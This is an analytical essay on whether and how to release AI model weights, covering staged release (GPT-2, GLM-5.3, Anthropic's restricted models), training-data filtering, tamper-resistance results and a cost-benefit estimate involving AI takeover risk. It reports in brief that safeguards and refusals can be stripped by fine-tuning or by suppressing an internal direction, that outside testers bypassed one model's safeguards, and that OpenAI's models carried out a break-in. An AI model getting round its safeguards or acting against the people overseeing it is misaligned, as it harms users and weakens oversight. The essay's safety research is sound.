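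Most people who were late to replace SHA-1 came to no harm, because a collision lets an attacker create two new files with the same hash but not a file that matches one somebody else already wrote. Users of MD5, an older hash function, fared worse. Researchers published MD5 collisions in 2004, and eight years later investigators found that the spyware Flame had used one to pass as genuine Microsoft code. Delay is even worse with encryption, because an attacker may already have stored every message sent in the meantime to decrypt later.

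Barker and Roginsky included the retirement of SHA-1 in their 2024 draft, alongside the schedule for other ageing algorithms. SHA-1's 25-year transition is unusually long compared with earlier ones, which took 10 to 20 years according to a NIST estimate reported by Pogorelec. That range is a better guide to y, the time a migration takes, than an optimistic project plan. An organisation that takes 15 years to migrate and needs its data to stay secret for 10 years risks having secrets exposed too early if the break comes within the next 25 years.

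### Making algorithms easy to swap

Organisations can shorten the next migration through cryptographic agility, which IBM describes as building systems so that somebody can swap an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. For example, a programmer can write an application that calls a shared library to sign files and leaves the choice of algorithm to a setting. When the algorithm becomes weak, an administrator changes the setting once instead of editing hundreds of programs. On the web, a browser sends a list of the algorithms it supports and the server picks one, so the two can adopt a new algorithm without every other computer changing on the same day.

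Swapping algorithms is harder when the new one needs more memory or processing power. A 3,072-bit RSA signature takes up 384 bytes, while one from the smallest version of ML-DSA takes up 2,420, according to Regenscheid's slides for NIST (2026). A smart card or sensor with room for only the shorter signature can't switch, however well its software is written. DiMolfetta reports an NSA warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Designers who plan for replacement therefore leave spare memory and processing power for algorithms that don't exist yet.

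Agility also creates a weakness. If two computers support both a strong algorithm and an old one, an attacker who can alter their messages may trick them into choosing the old one. In 2015, researchers showed that this worked against many websites that still supported deliberately weak keys from the 1990s. An organisation has to remove the old algorithm as well as add the new one, which is one reason NIST eventually disallows algorithms instead of just discouraging them.

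### What a migration depends on

Users need a replacement that many people have tried to break. Anyone who had replaced RSA with SIKE before 2022 would have ended up less secure. But testing takes time. NIST spent almost eight years on its first three standards, so an organisation that waits for a standard should add those years to y.

Somebody also has to set dates for the switch. A company that replaces its encryption alone pays the full cost, and may be unable to communicate with customers and suppliers who have not switched. A common date solves much of this problem if the authority setting it can enforce it and users trust the authority's reasons. In December 2026 the government strained that trust by asking organisations to hurry without naming the affected algorithms, so they could not judge which systems to replace first. Soghoian worries that the resulting panic will lead to rushed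 upgrades that cost more and take important services offline.

Finally, users must be able to act on the warning. Chrome can update itself on billions of devices, but a hospital with an old scanner depends on the manufacturer, which may have gone out of business. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor, quoted by Otto, expects critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff to struggle most. For systems that can't yet change, the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. That may delay a break, but it doesn't protect messages an attacker has already recorded.

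## The view that access should widen in stages

Advocates of staged release want a waiting period before a model's weights become public, much as cryptographers give users years of notice before they withdraw an algorithm. The developer gives access to a few people, then to more, and publishes the weights last or not at all. Each step produces evidence while the developer can still withdraw access, and defenders can use the model to repair weaknesses before attackers can download it.

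### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at staged release. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in fluent prose, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. Over the next nine months it published the model in four sizes.

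| 2019 | Size published | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Announced the full model and withheld it |
| May | 355 million | Gave the two larger sizes to research partners |
| August | 774 million | Reported on the first six months |
| November | 1.5 billion | Reported no strong evidence of misuse |

Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse online and considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size of GPT-2 and how soon other groups would copy the model. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10, and the averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the full model. The small last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write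 propaganda. OpenAI also thought its own detector, which recognised about 95% of the full model's text, was too unreliable to use alone.

Many researchers considered the delay pointless. Hugh Zhang argued in *The Gradient* that society copes with Photoshop because everyone knows what it can do, and that the same would be true of GPT-2. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Rowan Zellers and colleagues had meanwhile found that the best detector of text from Grover, their own news generator, was Grover itself, which was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best alternative. That is a good argument against keeping a model from defenders, but OpenAI had given its partners the larger versions of GPT-2 in May.

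Because of the copy from Brown, the delay can have kept GPT-2's capabilities from the public for about six months at most. Researchers used that time for studies that OpenAI then took into account, which is more than the critics expected. GPT-2 did little visible harm afterwards, so the delay probably prevented little harm, although OpenAI couldn't have known that in February.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest model to the largest. Each release was irreversible and gave only indirect evidence about the larger models. This approach is reasonable when capability rises smoothly with size, as the credibility ratings did. It would work badly for a model that can do something its smaller versions can't do at all.

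Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, later described the wider range of choices in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Her gradient has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on a website, available to other software through an interface (an API), downloadable, and fully open. Towards the closed end, a developer can control misuse, but it also holds more power and outsiders find its work harder to check. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't move it back to a more closed level, as it could with a model offered only through an API.

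### Project Glasswing

Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview by choosing who could use it. The model could find flaws in software and build working attacks on them without human help. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reports that about 50 partners got access in early April through a scheme called Project Glasswing and used the model to scan their own code. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and Anthropic was expanding the scheme.

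On 9 June Anthropic went further and launched two models of the same class after developing safeguards against misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026). It released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic has since offered Mythos 5 to more security teams, with multiple tiers of access, according to iTnews' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

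Anthropic can reverse any of these steps because it keeps the weights, but it couldn't control how long the head start lasted. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that models with similar abilities "have now arrived" and examines one of them, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (Zhipu). The preparation window is the time from when defenders first see a capability to when anyone can download it without safeguards. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, so the window was about 20 weeks, and only the first partners could work with Mythos Preview for all of it.

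Twenty weeks falls within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured between closed and open models in cybersecurity. If that lag holds, a leading developer gives defenders little extra time by restricting a model for longer, because someone else will have published an equivalent by then.

### The stages that Thinking Machines proposes

Project Glasswing does not lead to public weights. Thinking Machines has proposed a path that can:

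1. A limited group sends requests to the hosted model.
2. The general public gets the same access, and the company monitors use.
3. Users fine-tune the model on the company's computers, with their own data and training methods.
4. Anyone can download the weights.

Early access lets defenders find weaknesses and anticipate misuse. Fine-tuning lets them build their own tools. For example, the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, trained a model to find and repair flaws. Monitored public use can show what people try to do with a model before the controls are removed.

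Thinking Machines would also let vetted safety researchers examine a model's internals. It points out that researchers had to study open weights to learn how shallow refusals are. They found, for example, that suppressing a single direction in a model's internal activity could remove refusals, and that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. It is better for a developer to find such weaknesses before it releases the weights.

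At each step of the proposal, the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports. It may never publish the model, or it may publish one it once held back if defences improve. But the company acknowledges that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify the next step, what should stop the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Without those answers, two developers could follow the same four steps and reach opposite decisions about the same model. The company also has a commercial interest in the third step, since it offers hosted fine-tuning through its platform Tinker. It has not yet applied the full process to a model near the frontier, because its case for publishing Inkling relied on comparison with models already available.

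### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights by about two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said it needed time to test the model and strengthen controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that this seemed to be the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

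Under the plan quoted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, selected security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings first, followed by broader access and then release of the weights. But the steps overlapped. 杨 (2026), in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, reports that all subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model on the day of the announcement, and that new customers could sign up. Subscriptions started at $18 a month, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The security partners therefore had little or no head start over ordinary users, although Z.ai reserved the model's most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users.

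Z.ai also used software to screen incoming requests and monitor the model's written reasoning, and trained the model further to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring ran on Z.ai's platforms and don't come with the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the published model.

It is much less clear what the two weeks of testing achieved. 杨 reports that Z.ai meant to harden the model to limit its potential for attack while keeping its value for defence. When Z.ai announced the weights, it described the extra fortnight as a comprehensive safety evaluation, but neither 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) nor Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports any results from it. In the card, Z.ai says that cyber capability had developed faster than it expected, and gives the same scores for finding and exploiting flaws as it did on 14 August. Either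 the hardening left these abilities intact, or Z.ai didn't repeat the tests on the hardened version. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, later bypassed the model's safeguards in at least 64% of simulated attempts.

Z.ai had promised to publish "once the necessary safety evaluations and release preparations are complete", which required it to finish the tests but didn't require the model to pass them. It also announced the approximate date before it knew the results, and none of these accounts mentions a finding that would have changed its mind. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but Brockman gave the warning while Z.ai could still have stopped the release, and Z.ai kept to its timetable.

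Ending the stage became hard to reverse almost immediately. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on 27 August that a smaller version was already public. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the flagship's weights to 25 August, three days before the announcement, and counts 94,403 downloads by 2 September. By then, other developers had made compressed copies that run on cheaper machines.

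Z.ai justified publishing by arguing that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced tools too, and it offered to scan their code. Its previous model, GLM-5.2, had also been useful to defenders. Hugging Face used it to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests. A long restriction on open weights would sometimes leave a defender in that position without a tool.

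Interconnects, an AI newsletter, doubts that safeguards on a hosted model matter much when Z.ai or someone else is about to release the weights. It calls for governments or industry coalitions to prepare everyone who depends on software. It estimates that Z.ai usually releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, which makes Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. By that estimate, a two-week wait was a real commercial sacrifice for Z.ai, though it was too short to show much about the model.

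### What a stage can reveal about later hazards

Staging has a cost, because honest users have to wait. Let p be the chance that a model is too dangerous to publish, h the harm it would then do, and q the chance that the stage exposes the danger in time. Let s be the harm that defenders prevent by preparing during the stage if the release goes ahead anyway, and d the benefit that users lose by waiting. Staging is worthwhile if

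p × [q × h + (1 − q) × s] > d

Suppose p is 5%, h is 100 units and d is 1 unit. A stage with a 50% chance of exposing the danger is worth 2.5 units, even if defenders don't use the extra time.

The calculation changes when the danger comes from a method that nobody has invented yet. Suppose such methods appear at random, once every two years on average. The chance that one appears during a two-week stage is 1 − e^(−2/104), or about 2%. Over nine months, the length of GPT-2's release, the chance is 31%. With q at 2%, the two-week stage is worthwhile only if defenders use it to prevent more than 18 of the 100 units of harm. Apart from the length of GPT-2's release, these figures are invented. A short stage can still be justified against later hazards, but almost entirely by what defenders do during it.

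Evidence can arrive soon after a short stage ends, as Z.ai's own models show. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 22 June and less than eight weeks later announced GLM-5.3, which it had made from the same base model by further training alone. Two weeks of watching customers use GLM-5.2 would not have shown what that training could add.

Monitored use gives weaker evidence of safety than it seems to. If a company sees no serious misuse among 1,000 customers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a million similar people later download the model, as many as about 3,000 of them could be attackers. The customers may also differ from the people who download the model later, because an attacker who knows that the weights will be public in two weeks can wait and avoid leaving a record with the host.

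Hosted fine-tuning is more informative because outsiders can change the model as well as prompt it. On a service such as Tinker, they choose the training data and the loss function, the formula that measures the model's errors during training. If a customer's training makes a general model much better at finding software flaws, the company can find out while it can still revoke access. Thousands of customers will also try ideas that the company's own testers did not think of.

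Hosted fine-tuning gives only a lower bound on what outsiders could extract from the weights, though probably a better one than the developer would get alone. The customers with the most dangerous aims are the least likely to train under observation, and a responsible host would stop them if they did. Customers also can't alter parts of the model that the service doesn't expose.

A longer stage could also let the developer measure how the hazard grows, a use that advocates of longer stages have not developed. While it still hosts the model, the developer could repeat its own worst-case attack every three months, with the same budget and the newest methods. Suppose the model scores 45, 49, 51 and 52 against a red line at 60. The developer would then have measured some of the growth its safety margin must cover, using this model rather than an older one. If the scores were 45, 49, 54 and 60,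 it would have avoided an irreversible release. However, these tests would not show the effect of a new tool that appeared in the second year. Thinking Machines also wants stages to move quickly enough for defenders' lessons to remain relevant, which conflicts with waiting long enough to measure growth.

Publishing the weights at the end is as irreversible as publishing them on the first day, whatever the developer learns from the earlier stages. The developer still needs a safety margin in case the hazard grows after publication.

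### Conditions for leaving a stage

A stage only delays release unless its results can change what happens next. A developer can make sure of this by setting exit criteria before the tests begin. Z.ai, for example, could have promised on 14 August to publish only if an outside team with a stated budget trained the model for attacks and still failed to break into a set of realistic networks. Readers could then have judged whether the test was hard enough and whether the model had passed.

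A stop condition covers events that the tests don't. A developer might suspend the release if a new method raised the model's worst-case score by more than five points, or if a partner found a class of flaw that nobody yet knew how to fix. The release then stays suspended until someone shows that it is safe to resume. Without a stop condition, developers tend to keep to an announced date because customers are expecting the weights and rivals may publish first.

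Measuring defenders' readiness is harder. Project Glasswing's total of 10,000 vulnerabilities is the number partners found, but an attacker's chances depend on how many machines still lack the fix. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that partners find 1,000 serious flaws and software makers fix 80 a month. They would have fixed 40 after two weeks and would need more than 11 months to fix 90%, plus the time owners need to install the updates. A person who finds a single flaw often gives the software company 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. Thinking Machines compares staged release to this practice, but a capable model can expose many flaws at once, in the products of companies that have never heard of the model.

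End dates in cryptography, such as those set by NIST and Chrome, are stronger than these stages because they bind users as well as makers. Z.ai set a date for GLM-5.3, but no hospital or bank had to do anything before then. The model's licence does bind some users. According to noze, a company that offers the model as a service must pass a security review by Z.ai if its group's revenue exceeds $10 billion a year. This rule covers only a few very large hosts, which are among those best able to monitor misuse, and attackers can ignore the licence.

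Governments can set deadlines for defenders. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. The default deadline for recent flaws was two weeks, about as long as Z.ai's notice. But an agency can meet such a deadline only if somebody has already found the flaw and written a fix, and the order doesn't apply to private companies.

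## The view that dangerous capability should be kept out of public weights

A developer that doubts defenders will be ready in time can choose not to publish the dangerous capability. It can withhold the weights of every model above a chosen level of capability, or it can publish a model that never learned the dangerous material, which leaves less in the weights for later methods to extract.

### Withholding the most capable models

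Publishing the source code of ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers, because outsiders find flaws and everyone can install the repairs. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that the balance will probably shift towards attackers as AI models come to match people across a broad range of mental tasks. They gave four reasons:

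- Attackers can disable a published model's safeguards and fine-tune it to add dangerous abilities.
- Access to the weights shows attackers weaknesses that they couldn't easily have found otherwise.
- Studying a model's flaws takes a lot of time and money, and there is often no straightforward fix.
- A developer that does find a fix can't make people install it.

The comparison with software fails most clearly when the danger comes from a capability rather than a flaw. A programmer can patch a security hole in a web server, but a model that can help someone design a pathogen does so with the same knowledge of biology that makes it useful to a vaccine laboratory.

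Seger and colleagues concluded that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They might become safe to publish once society is better prepared. Waiting is valuable when nobody knows how far a hazard will grow. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it next year if better elicitation turns out to add little, but it can't take back a published model if elicitation adds a lot.

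*Beyond the Binary* argues that developers should have to show credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated before they publish a model's weights. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, also by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, adds that stronger models should meet stricter conditions. It suggests that in high-stakes areas, some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes, as with some medical databases. However, each verified user would hold a complete copy, and a single leak would make the model public, so this arrangement suits a few well-guarded laboratories better than thousands of companies.

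A rule against publishing models above a certain level of dangerous capability still needs a safety margin, because better elicitation can later push a model released just below the limit over it. Seger and colleagues partly allow for this by asking developers to consider how others might fine-tune or otherwise alter a model.

### How *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering

Filtering removes documents about a dangerous subject from the training data before pre-training begins. To test how well this works, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance*, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They filtered out biology that is related to weapons but harmless enough to use in public research. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

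Their filter had two steps. A simple program first looked for specialist terms, which an AI model had picked out of 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small language model then judged the rest. For the main phase of training, the researchers used only the first step and removed every document it flagged, about 8% of the total. In a short final phase, the first step alone removed 9.4% of documents, while both steps together removed 5%. The two-step filter took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

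The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no overall loss of knowledge outside biology.

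To imitate an attacker, the researchers trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 further steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. They resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

But the whole attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. The researchers acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands, and they expect good training text to be harder to get. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000. This obstacle may not last, however, because once one person has assembled such a collection, others can copy it as easily as they copy weights.

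Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information with the question. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, helped in this case. No combination of defences worked against both further training and access to the text.

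In 2025 the researchers thought this weakness would give attackers little extra help, since anyone with a search tool could read the papers without a model. The lead author, O'Brien (2026), has since changed his mind and writes that he was thinking too much about the chatbots of 2025. He already knows how to program, but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments. He now thinks filtering alone is not enough for open weights and worries that *Deep Ignorance* was "too rosy".

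### Later results on filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered training data to remove medical knowledge from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering individual tokens preserved more of the useful biology than filtering whole documents. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models got larger, but the largest open models have more than a thousand times as many parameters as any model in the study.

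A little training can still undo the effect. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression, which trains the model during pre-training to do badly on the unwanted subject. At the largest model size tested, a filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered one at predicting such papers. Adding suppression raised this to 2.09 million, about 21 times as many, but still only 0.010% of the pre-training tokens.

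Training on the excluded data can also improve models that work with biological sequences instead of words. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning a genome model, Evo 2, on the viral genomes missing from its training data improved some abilities that have both beneficial and harmful uses. Nobody knows how much of the lost ability this restored, because there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison.

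The filtered models in *DETER* caught up much faster than those in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the tests differ. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs to know facts to answer questions about them. Restoring a usable ability may therefore take much more text than *DETER* reports. Still, none of these studies gives a reason to think that a filtered model can't learn the missing subject at all.

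Filtering also depends on accurate labels, because a filter that is too narrow misses dangerous documents and one that is too broad removes useful knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to avoid this choice by directing what a model learns from dangerous text into a reserved part of the network, which the developer then sets to zero. What the model learns from unlabelled dangerous text tends to end up there too. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models made of many specialised sub-networks, moving the hazardous knowledge into a few that the developer can remove. A company could then publish the reduced model and keep the complete one on its own computers for vetted biologists to use.

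### Why tamper resistance shrinks under testing

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a harmful ability hard to restore after the developer has suppressed it. Some methods simulate an attacker's further training and adjust the weights so that the attacker gains little from it. Others disrupt the model's internal activity on dangerous topics.

Developers of these methods often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other teams do the testing, the best results fall to several hundred training steps. One reason is that developers tend to prepare for a narrow class of attacks, and outsiders try different ones. Suppression also seems to leave much of the knowledge in the weights, so an attacker has to recover it rather than teach it from scratch. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general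 knowledge and fluency.

Inconsistent tests also make the early results look better than they are. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that researchers have used different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It tested 21 open models against the same nine attacks and found that current defences added after pre-training largely failed. *Beyond the Binary* notes that even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it.

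A reported durability of 10,000 steps is therefore, like the key length of a cipher, only an upper limit on the protection.

### Which abilities filtering can reach

Filtering works best on knowledge that a model can get only from particular documents. O'Brien and colleagues think this explains why it worked for specialised biology but not for habits such as abusive language, which require no precise knowledge. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

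Even in biology, a developer may have to remove a lot of training text for filtering to work. Anthropic trained pairs of models with and without text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The UK AI Security Institute says this reduced harmful capabilities while preserving beneficial ones. But Anthropic later decided against relying on filtering to prevent misuse of its own models for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most directly relevant text had a small effect, and the company thought a filter broad enough to work would make the models much less useful to scientists. Casper and colleagues say OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was also ineffective.

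Cyberattacks are harder still, because the skills overlap with ordinary programming. In October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 3-trillion-parameter-class model, and said it had reduced the model's ability to attack computers before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) gives the details. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to keep the model's general coding skills. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. It still did better than Moonshot's previous model.

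The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed about 96% of the time (1 − 0.19²), compared with 90.5% for a single attempt with the unfiltered model. Real failures are probably not independent, so the gain from a second attempt would be smaller.

The developer of another model, Beam, excluded attack code, malware and practical hacking instructions from its training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) nevertheless rates the model's ability to attack without human help as "competent but clearly bounded", based on 50 challenges from the security company Irregular. It is hard to tell how much the filtering limited this ability without scores for an unfiltered version.

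These differences affect how each hazard can grow after release.

| Ability | Mainly depends on | Effect of filtering | What can raise it after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised biology | Facts in particular documents | Large, if the filter covers the whole field | Training on the missing documents, or tools that supply them |
| Cyberattack | Programming, reasoning and persistence | Modest in Moonshot's test | Almost any improvement in coding or agent skills |
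| Harmful inclinations | Little precise knowledge | Inconsistent | Most kinds of elicitation |

In biology, filtering the training data can prevent later methods from extracting knowledge the model would otherwise have had. The hazard can still grow if somebody compiles the missing texts or connects the model to a good search tool. A filtered model may be worse at using such a tool, since experts search their field better than novices do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. A model given more computation per task might also work out some of the missing facts from general science.

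In cybersecurity, the hazard can return without anyone intending it. Someone who trains Kimi to repair software more reliably may also make it better at finding the flaws. Similarly, further training alone gave GLM-5.3 more cyber capability than Z.ai expected. A filter like Moonshot's therefore lowers a model's initial cyber capability but probably does little to slow its growth.

### What public weights provide and what could replace them

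Seger and colleagues recognise three main benefits of publishing weights: outsiders can examine a model, research advances faster, and control of the technology spreads beyond a few companies. They suggest developers could pursue each benefit in other ways, by giving researchers and auditors deeper access to hosted models, organising secure collaborations, and letting the public take part in decisions about AI. They also recommend staged release, and admit that all these alternatives have shortcomings.

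Deeper access could give auditors much of what they get from public weights, provided the developer doesn't choose only friendly auditors. It works less well for open-ended research. Casper and colleagues note that independent teams could study a model near the frontier because DeepSeek had published R1. O'Brien has doubts about filtering, but he also values open weights for safety research, as something to study and as a source of AI labour if access to hosted models becomes scarce. The guardrails on Anthropic's hosted Fable model have already flagged some of the technical work in his safety research.

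Local control is the hardest benefit to replace. A public consultation doesn't help a clinic that wants to process records without sending them to another company, or to keep using a model after its host withdraws it. One compromise is to run part of a model on the user's computers and the rest on the developer's. But this is slower, and Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the developer's part when it is small.

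Withholding weights also gives the companies that host the best models more power over who may use them and for what. The economic cost of withholding them is uncertain. *Beyond the Binary* cites nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects on GitHub in 2024, but acknowledges there is little direct evidence about the value of advanced open models.

Filtering training data lets the public keep access to the weights, but the developer still decides what information goes into the model. *Position* (2026) argues that the same methods can be used to suppress specific information. A government could adapt the design of a biology filter to remove accounts of a massacre, and users might never notice. Publishing the filter's rules would help outsiders check for this, but a precise list of the removed texts could also help attackers find them.

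### Greenblatt's estimate of costs and benefits

One can argue against campaigning for restrictions while accepting that open models could kill a lot of people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that publishing models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world where only well-guarded hosted models have this ability (Greenblatt (2025), *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*).

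Most of this estimate comes from a small chance of a very lethal pandemic. Greenblatt put the deaths from COVID-19 at around 30 million and thought that these open models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate also depends on how far the increase exceeds 0.1 points and on the possibility of even worse pandemics. Greenblatt stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

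If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing are that large, and would consider such releases harmful if there were no other considerations.

The other consideration is the risk that people lose control of much more powerful AI. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights could reduce that risk by helping safety researchers outside the big companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks this benefit probably outweighs the deaths that open weights could cause.

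Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so preventing 1/16,000 of those expected deaths would offset the 100,000 deaths in a year. But an equally small increase in the risk would add another 100,000 expected deaths, and Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also speed up the development of dangerous AI. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on whether open weights make a takeover more or less likely, which is very hard to measure. Someone who thinks governments and companies will handle the risk of a takeover well has much less reason to accept the yearly deaths.

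Greenblatt doesn't campaign for these releases either, and would consider it aggressive for a company to make one on its own. But Greenblatt advises people worried about AI takeover not to put political effort into opposing them, because open models are popular and the fight would take too much of that effort. Greenblatt would rather press companies to keep their safety promises, test honestly and support better screening of synthetic DNA orders. Greenblatt also thinks companies should filter out virology data, and guesses that this might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. On the central estimate, a reduction of that size would prevent 50,000 to 67,000 expected deaths a year.

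Greenblatt thinks open weights would probably become harmful once a model could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half or sustain and copy itself without human help. The harm would be clearer if models could substantially speed up research on new biological weapons. Giving safety researchers better access to hosted models would also weaken the case for publishing weights.

Growth in the hazard after publication makes this calculation less favourable. A model that is below those levels on release day may cross one of them later. Greenblatt also expects the yearly death toll to rise as people design more dangerous viruses and the knowledge spreads. The benefit to safety research is probably greatest while the model is close to the frontier, but the copies will remain available long after researchers have moved on to newer models.

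## How far fixed weights can be improved

The case for a wide safety margin, or for withholding a model altogether, is much stronger if outsiders can greatly improve the model after publication. Test scores alone are a poor measure of improvement, because a five-point gain can matter much more on one test than on another.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, dealt with this by converting each improvement into training computation. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the new method. It takes four steps to calculate:

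1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with computation C.
2. Add the new method and measure the higher performance p*.
3. Estimate the training computation C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that the improvement was equivalent to increasing the smaller model's training computation more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

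| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use five tools (Toolformer) | Above 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | Above 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Above 9 | None | 10 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Above 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
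| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods in the survey improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The survey estimates that the computation for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million. If Toolformer's method worked equally well at that scale, $50,000 of fine-tuning would improve the model as much as raising its training budget to $1 billion, though only on tasks where the tools help.

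Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. They took the figures from other people's papers, which tend to report methods that worked. The comparison with GPT-3 probably overstates Toolformer's gain, because researchers later found that GPT-3's developers could have trained a better model with the same computation. The gains also vary by task. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain above 3,900 on following instructions but none on many other language tests.

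A gain measured on a small model may not apply to a large one either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies improvements in pre-training, therefore treats the gain as a function of the amount of computation instead of a single number. Davidson and colleagues noted that some methods only start to work when a model is large enough. The evidence from 2023 shows that cheap methods could produce large gains, but a developer can't use it to predict how much a model with hundreds of billions of parameters will improve.

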